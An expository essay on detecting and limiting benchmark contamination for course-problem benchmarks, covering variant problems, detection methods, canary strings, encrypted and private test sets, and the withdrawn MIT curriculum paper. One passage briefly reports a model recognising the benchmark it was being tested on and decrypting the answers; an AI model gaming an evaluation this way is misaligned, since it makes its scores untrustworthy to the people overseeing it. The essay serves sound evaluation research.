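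Changing the numbers also doesn't work for every course problem. The answer to the block-and-wall problem is the formula L√(m/M), so someone who remembers it can plug in any numbers. A variant would have to require a different quantity, such as the puck's speed when the block is closest to the wall.

### "None of the other answers"

*None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) replaces the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers". That option is then the correct one, and remembering the original answer no longer leads directly to it. The paper applies this method to MMLU and to UNED-ACCESS 2024, the unpublished university entrance questions. The table gives the accuracy of five of the models on the English versions.

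| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, changed | UNED-ACCESS, original | UNED-ACCESS, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 92% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 85% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 87% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 60% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 72% | 14% |

The models lost an average of 57% of their original accuracy on MMLU and 50% on UNED-ACCESS. Sánchez Salido and colleagues conclude that the models with the largest drops rely mostly on memory. But the models lost nearly as much accuracy on UNED-ACCESS, whose questions they had little chance to see, so most of the drop must have another cause.

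One likely cause is that models tend to avoid the new option. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 9% of the changed MMLU questions right, while random guessing among four options would give 25%. The team point out that "None of the others" is seldom the right answer in ordinary tests, and a model can learn that from its training data. The changed questions can also be harder. Someone who recognises the capital of Australia in a list can stop there, but someone who has to choose "none" must rule out every city on it. For a calculation, the extra work is small, since the solver gets 9.9 and sees that it isn't listed.

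The extra loss on MMLU could come from contamination, from MMLU's wrong options being harder to rule out, or from UNED-ACCESS having fewer wrong options on some questions. The paper cites as a further sign of contamination that accuracy fell more in each test's original language than in translation, but its averages show the reverse. On MMLU, which was written in English, the drop was 56.9% in English and 58.4% in Spanish. On UNED-ACCESS, which was written in Spanish, it was 49.8% in Spanish and 50.2% in English.

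### Problems from before and after a training date

New competitions allow a simpler test. If a model's training data ends in June, it can't contain a problem first written for a November contest. A researcher can compare the model's accuracy on contests before and after June. A sharp fall suggests that the earlier problems were in the training data, but the later contests may just have been harder. With 30 problems on each side and accuracy around 60%, the difference has a standard error of about 13 points, so only a very large fall would be distinguishable from chance.

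Comparing a model's scores on problems from before and after its training cutoff seldom works for course problems, because an exam can be newer than the problems in it. An instructor could put the block-and-wall problem in an exam next spring, and it would look new even though Harvard posted a solution in 2003. If every problem in a benchmark has circulated for years, none belongs in the "after" group. Comparing them with newly written problems mixes the effect of exposure with any difference in difficulty.

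A university with good records could reduce that mixing by matching each old problem with a new one that students found equally hard. For the old problem, it would use results from the first time the problem was set, before the answer had spread among students. The Hong Kong homework system, for example, stores every attempt. On 100 randomly chosen problems, students averaged 56.5% on their first try and 96.1% on their last. But problems that are equally hard for students may not be equally hard for a model, so a small difference between its scores on the old and new problems would still mean little.

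### How reliable the checks are

Researchers who have compared these methods are mostly pessimistic. Landgrebe and Smith report that Nourbakhsh and colleagues reviewed 55 studies in 2026 and found no method consistently reliable across types of contamination, levels of access and stages of training. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* reviews 50 papers and tests three common assumptions behind the methods. Detectors based on these assumptions could do about as badly as random guessing on data from the first stage of training.

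Mathis (2025), in *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs*, tested detection methods on mathematics problems and found that none could reliably separate contaminated problems from clean ones, and that combining the methods didn't help significantly. Mathis suggests that the contaminated problems had entered the training data incidentally, which leaves fainter traces than deliberate training on a benchmark. Most leaked course problems probably enter training data the same way.

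CoDeC's 99.9% is consistent with these results, because it is easier to recognise a whole dataset than a single item. A shift in probability too small to detect in one problem can be obvious across a thousand. A curator may therefore learn that a model is familiar with a collection without learning which problems to remove.

Contamination is even harder to detect in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Samuel, Zhou and Zou (2025) had already warned in *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* that researchers often validated detectors on early models and traditional benchmarks. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* then found that detectors could pick up leaked items after a model was trained on worked examples, but that a short period of reinforcement learning hid most of the signs. When the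 leak came in a final round of training on a model that already reasoned well, most detectors did little better than guessing.

*Controllable Contamination Detection for Reliable LLM Evaluation with Statistical Guarantees* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines several detectors and limits the share of contaminated items among those it keeps as clean. This is a more useful goal for a curator than a verdict on every problem. But such a guarantee normally needs reference items known to be contaminated or clean, and nobody outside the company that trained a closed model has a list of the course problems in its training data.

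### What a curator can run on a closed model

A curator of course problems can't use Min-K% or CoDeC on a model that returns only text. The most useful check is to give several models the original problems and two or three variants of each, with web access off and several attempts per version. Someone has to verify the answers to the variants first. The variants may be harder than the originals, but every model gets the same ones. If one model's score drops 12 points on the variants and the others drop 4, exposure to the originals has probably raised its score more than theirs.

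The size of the benchmark limits how much recall a comparison of original and variant problems can detect. Suppose a model could solve half of CFE-Bench's 449 problems without having seen them, and also recalls the answers to a random 10% of the full set. If the variants are equally hard and recall doesn't help on them, the model scores 55% on the originals and 50% on the variants. If its result differs between original and variant on a fifth of the problems, the standard error of the difference is √(0.20/449), or about 2 points, so the 5-point drop would be noticeable but not conclusive. For a model that could solve 95% without having seen them, the same recall would add only half a point, which this test could not detect.

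The curator can add a completion test, which gives each model the first half of a solution that is already public and asks it to continue. Repeating the test on newly written solutions shows how much a model can guess without having seen them. If a model reproduces a misprint that appears in only one instructor's solution, it has almost certainly trained on a copy of that solution. A web search for the problem's original wording can show how widely the problem has spread.

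These checks can give good evidence that a model has seen some of the problems but can't show that it has seen none. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends reporting "no contamination detected" as a result that holds only for the method and access used. The result also applies only to the model tested. As Angulo and colleagues argue, nobody can certify a benchmark as clean when it is released, because the next model may train on it.

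## What to publish and what to withhold

Anyone can download CFE-Bench's data and code. A curator who worries that later models will train on a benchmark can release less. The table lists the usual options, from most open to most secret.

| Release format | What it prevents | What it relies on | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything public | Nothing by itself | Developers filtering their training data | Questions, answers, marking and scores |
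| Public, with an identifying string | Accidental training on marked copies | Developers searching for the string | The same |
| Encrypted, with a public key | Accidental copying by crawlers | Users not reposting the decrypted text | The same, after decryption |
| Questions without answers | Training on the curator's answers | Nobody else posting the answers | The questions, but not the answer key |
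| A public part and a held-out set | Training on the curator's copy of the held-out set | The curator's security, and providers not using their logs | The public part, and any gap between the two scores |
| Fully private | Training on the curator's copy of any item | The same, plus trust in the curator | Only what the curator reports |

None of these formats affects copies that existed before the benchmark, so if a problem comes from a public course page, the curator can only avoid adding another copy.

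Publishing a test in full lets outsiders find its mistakes. Outside researchers could count the wrong answers in GSM8K and Humanity's Last Exam only because they could read both tests. HELM, an evaluation project at Stanford, also publishes its prompts, the models' replies and its scoring programs, so readers can trace a score back to a single reply. HELM makes exceptions for some medical items to protect patients' privacy, according to Truong and colleagues.

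### Identifying strings

A canary string is a long random code that a curator puts in every file of a benchmark. The code is very unlikely to appear anywhere else by chance, so a developer can search training data for it and drop any document that contains it. Outsiders can also check whether a model can reproduce the code. If it can, it has almost certainly trained on some document that included it. The best-known string belongs to BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks from 2022. Many later benchmarks include the same code so that developers can filter them all out with one search.

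The evidence that developers respect these canary strings is mixed. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4-base, an early form of GPT-4, could both reproduce the BIG-bench string. They may have learned it from blog posts about AI evaluation, where it also appears. But GPT-4-base could also recall large parts of the code for four of the 19 tasks tested, which is much harder to explain unless it trained on the benchmark.

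A later blog post, *reasons to care about canary strings*, adds Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 to the list of models that reproduce the string. It also reports that Dave Orr, an AI product manager at Google, confirmed that the company doesn't filter by canary string. Google looks for the text of benchmark questions instead. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini defended this as the stronger method, because it also finds questions copied without the string, but said they would prefer both.

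Using both methods makes sense because each catches copies that the other misses. A developer can match questions only from benchmarks it knows about and has chosen to check. The *K2-Horizon* team, for example, removed matches for only 18 benchmarks. A shared string works even for a small benchmark of course problems that the developer has never heard of.

Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it removes documents containing canary strings from its training data and searches for text that matches benchmarks. Even so, the data still contained reworded questions, official solutions and model-written answers from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. On one question, the model's working led to 60,671, but it gave the correct answer, 237. Anthropic now asks curators to put canary strings in their benchmarks and people who test models to put them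 in the models' responses.

*Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that a string can't stop a developer who wants to train on the benchmark, but it is still worth adding because it takes almost no effort. For course problems, the larger weakness is that the string marks only the benchmark's copy. A filter that looks for strings would miss the Harvard solution to the block-and-wall problem. Instructors could add a string to future solution sheets, but a student who copied a single question would probably leave the string out.

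### Encrypted questions and unreadable ones

A curator can encrypt the files and publish the key beside them, so that crawlers collect unreadable text but a person can decrypt it in a minute. This prevents accidental contamination until somebody posts the decrypted version. It is less effective against models that can search the web and run code. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* describes two runs in which a model identified the test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

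*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls for a format that people can use for testing but not for training. A typical language model computes lists of numbers for each token of a question at each of its layers, and stores some of them so that it doesn't have to reprocess the question for every new word of its answer. The paper proposes publishing these stored numbers, with the answer in plain text, and keeping the question's words secret. A model could answer the question from the stored numbers, but standard training needs the words.

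The format must make it impractical to recover the words, let the model answer about as well as it would from the text, and allow the numbers to be converted for other models, which represent the same text with different numbers. The curator would prepare the numbers with one or more widely used "anchor" models, and anyone testing a different model would have to convert them first.

The first requirement looks hard to meet. In the first layer of a typical model, the stored numbers for a token depend only on the token and its position. Anyone with a copy of the anchor model could compute these numbers for every token in its vocabulary and recover the question word by word by looking up the matches. Unless the curator disguises or omits that layer, the format protects the question little more than encrypting it and publishing the key would.

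The conversion also makes low scores hard to interpret, because either a weak model or a bad conversion could cause them. Outsiders can't normally insert such numbers into a closed model, which accepts only ordinary inputs such as text and images. The proposal is therefore more promising for open models, and for preventing accidental contamination, than for stopping a determined developer.

### Questions without answers

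If a curator publishes only the questions, a developer can't copy the answer key. But a strong model can solve many course problems, and a developer could treat the answer it gives most often as the correct one. Other people may also post solutions, as they did long ago for problems such as the block and the wall.

The curator has to mark every submission, and the marks can reveal the answers. Even if a website reports only the total score, a developer who changes one answer and sees the total rise by one learns that the new answer is right. The curator can limit the number of submissions, or use some questions for feedback and others for the final ranking, as the competition site Kaggle does.

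If the questions are published but the answer key is withheld, outsiders can judge whether a question is clear and work out the answer themselves, but they can't check their answer against the key. A sign error in the key could therefore go unnoticed for years.

### A public half and a hidden half

A curator who publishes some complete items and hides the rest lets outsiders judge the quality of the set without seeing all of it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the 20,000 multiple-choice questions in *MMLU-CF* into a public half and a hidden half, with similar subjects and difficulty. A developer who wants a score on the hidden half asks the team to run the model.

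The two scores were close for every model at release. If a later model does noticeably better on the public half, it has probably trained on those questions. If *a* is again the share of items it could solve by itself, and *q* the share of public answers it recalls, the expected gap is

public score − hidden score = q(1 − a)

If each half has 10,000 questions and a model can solve 70% of them, the gap between its scores on the public and withheld halves has a standard error of about 0.65 points. Recalling 4% of the public answers would produce a gap about twice that size. A split of CFE-Bench's 449 problems would be far less sensitive. For a model that could solve half of them, the standard error would be 4.7 points, and the model would have to recall about 19% of the public answers to produce a gap twice the standard error.

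The gap between scores on the public and hidden halves shows only leaks that affect one half more than the other. Zhao and colleagues took all the questions from public websites, so a model could have trained on the originals of both halves. To reduce this problem, they had GPT-4o reword the questions, shuffled the options, and replaced one option with "None of the other choices" in about half of the eligible questions. They also checked the questions with models from three companies, so those companies' servers received the hidden half before the benchmark came out.

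Every model scored lower on MMLU-CF than on MMLU, with OpenAI's o1 falling from 92.3% to 80.3%. Zhao and colleagues see this partly as a sign that MMLU is contaminated. But they also chose harder questions, and the "none" option makes questions harder still. Applying the same three changes to both benchmarks gives a better comparison. GPT-4o lost 8.2 points on MMLU and 6.4 on the MMLU-CF questions. Contamination could explain that difference of about 2 points, but not the whole fall between the two benchmarks.

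### A private bank of exam questions

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) keep all the questions in *LLMEval-3* private. They collected undergraduate and postgraduate exam questions from Chinese universities, and more than 30 experts removed the faulty ones, leaving 78,009. A language model then produced further versions, for example by turning a four-option multiple-choice question into four fill-in-the-blank questions. The bank now has over 220,000 items, and the team keep adding more.

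Each run draws 1,000 items at random, and the system removes the answers before sending the questions to the model. GPT-4o marks each reply from 0 to 3. Because each run uses different questions, chance affects comparisons more than it would if every model got the same ones. Over three runs, the difference between two models scoring around 91% has a standard error of up to about 0.7 points. DeepSeek-R1 (91.23) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (91.07), second and third in the main results, are therefore tied.

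The large bank protects the questions less than its size suggests. The team tested nearly 50 models at least three times each, sending about 150,000 questions in total. If the team drew these at random from the bank's 220,000 items, it used about half of them and, because many items are versions of the same original, about 85% of the originals in some form. Through testing, each model's provider received only some of these questions, but GPT-4o marked the replies, so its provider probably saw nearly all of them, perhaps with the answers.

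Keeping problems secret also doesn't prevent saturation, as the earlier comparison of public and private benchmarks suggested. The best model had already scored 93.67, and the team describes a ceiling of around 90% that all the models approach.

The best model in the ranking was Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro, made by ByteDance, where several of the paper's authors work. This doesn't show that anything was wrong with the ranking, but because the benchmark isn't public, sceptical readers can't rerun the test and have to trust the team.

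### Private questions with a public design

Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private and making its design public. The content includes the questions, the answers and the rules for marking and combining them. The design includes what the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so.

Truong and colleagues mainly follow the example of the SAT, the American college admission test. The College Board, which runs it, keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. Truong and colleagues argue that AI tests need stricter secrecy, because students remember only part of an exam but a hosted model's provider receives all of it.

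A college can check SAT scores against its students' later grades, but AI benchmarks such as CFE-Bench have no such outside measure. If CFE-Bench's design were published, readers would learn how the team built it but not whether a high score predicts anything useful.

The College Board also has little reason to care which student comes first. Scale AI, by contrast, ranks models on its private SEAL tests and sells training data to the companies that develop them. Truong and colleagues warn that the tests could resemble the data it sells, which would favour its customers. Scale publishes its general method and has planned outside reviews, but reviewers would have to examine the questions to tell whether they resemble that data.

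Secrecy also makes selective reporting easier. Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two anonymous models' replies, let companies test unreleased models. Truong and colleagues cite a report that Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 there and published only the strongest. The curator of a private test can reduce this problem by publishing how many versions each company submitted.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests companies' face recognition software on hidden images and publishes detailed reports. Companies submit their software to the institute, so the images don't have to reach the companies' servers. A university could do the same with an unpublished exam and an open model, but the developer of a closed model would have to hand over the model or run it in an environment that neither side could copy from.

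Truong and colleagues' division seems right except for the marking rules, which should be public, at least for course problems. Faults in these rules are common, and outsiders can often find them without seeing the questions. For example, anyone who reads CFE-Bench's instructions can see that the judge may lose the units before it compares two values. Publishing that rule would barely help a developer cheat.

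### What publication costs a course

Publishing a course problem can make it useless to the person who wrote it, because students find disclosed problems much easier, as the Charité's exams showed. An instructor with seven good quantum mechanics problems may need all of them for the next exam, and writing replacements takes time. Researchers who test models on live exams therefore sometimes withhold the questions and share them only with colleagues who promise to keep them from students.

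SysEduBench has a private repository for such material, which people can access only after contacting the team. But publishing results can also spoil an assignment. The project's sys-intelligence leaderboard includes a full record of what the agent did in every run. If the agent succeeded on a programming assignment, that record is likely to contain working code, which next year's students could copy even if the instructor never released a solution. A curator could avoid this by publishing such records only for assignments that the course has retired.

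Secrecy can also hurt students, because old exams are good practice material. If an instructor stops posting them to protect a benchmark, some students will still get copies from friends, and the others will be at a disadvantage.

### Consent and the MIT curriculum paper

Posting a problem sheet on a public page lets people read it, but doesn't necessarily give them the right to republish it. Gao and colleagues thank six instructors for letting them use and release their materials. SysEduBench asks most contributors to declare that they have the right to share what they submit. That makes contributors responsible for checking who owns an exam, which may be difficult if several lecturers wrote it or a figure came from a textbook.

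*Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* (Zhang, Florin and colleagues, 2023) shows what can go wrong. The paper, released on 15 June 2023, presented 4,550 questions and solutions from the courses that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) requires for degrees in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science. It reported that GPT-3.5 solved a third of the curriculum and that GPT-4, with carefully designed prompts, solved every question in a test set without images.

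Three MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, published a critique within days. At least 10 of the 288 test questions they examined were impossible to answer from the information given, according to Proginn's *GPT-4拿MIT满分遭质疑!爆火论文数据集漏洞百出,马库斯、LeCun震惊*. One was described as a variation on problem 2, but problem 2 was missing. Another was a statement that didn't ask anything. A student could have turned back a page or asked the lecturer, but GPT-4 had only the extracted text. A perfect score on such questions strongly suggested a problem with the test.

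The prompts explain part of the result. For each question, the program searched the dataset for similar questions and added them to the prompt with their solutions, as examples. This is fair if the examples differ enough from the test question. But 14 of the questions were duplicates or near-duplicates, and some prompts contained the test question itself with its answer. Wccftech's *no chatgpt 4 cant get an mit degree* summarises the students' other main complaint, that the grading was unreliable because GPT-4 had marked its own answers.

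Iddo Drori, one of the 15 authors, withdrew the paper on 24 June. The withdrawal notice cites a lack of permission to release the data or the model trained on it, and doesn't mention these errors. Three of his co-authors, all MIT professors, issued a public statement the same day.

The students found the errors quickly because they could read the questions. If the team had kept the dataset private, they would have avoided publishing other people's exams, but the perfect score might have stood for much longer. Getting each instructor's approval first would have helped with both problems, since whoever wrote problem 2 would probably have noticed that it was missing.

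### Delayed release

A curator can also hide problems for a fixed period and then publish them. Truong and colleagues recommend replacing hidden questions regularly. For example, a curator with 400 hidden problems could publish the 100 oldest with their solutions every spring and add 100 new ones. Each problem would stay hidden for four years, and consecutive editions would share 300 problems, which the curator could use to compare models tested in different years.

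Replacing problems more often leaves less time for them to leak but takes more review. CFE-Bench's reviewers spent about two hours for each problem they kept, so adding 100 new problems a year would take about 200 hours. Replacing the whole set every year would take about 800 hours and leave no problems in common from one year to the next. Al-Lawati and colleagues similarly object that constantly updated benchmarks make it hard to track progress over time.

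The delay also lets outsiders check old results. When the curator first uses a set, they can publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. After the release, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the models were tested on these questions. They can then look for wrong answers and correct the old scores.

The release date for an instructor's problem should depend on the course. Someone who plans to use a problem in two more exams could give it to a curator now, on condition that it stays hidden until after the second. In return, the instructor could ask to receive, before the next class sits the exam, any errors that reviewers or models find. Once the problem is public, students can practise on it with a checked solution, but the instructor has to stop using it in exams, as South Korea's medical examiners did with the questions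 they released.

The curator gets a problem that a class has already tested and that nobody has posted online. The instructor may also be able to supply anonymous aggregate statistics, such as the problem's difficulty coefficient and discrimination, which CFE-Bench doesn't have. The main risk for the instructor is that the problem reaches AI companies' servers before the next exam. If that matters, the curator can test the problem only on open models run on its own computers until the instructor retires it.
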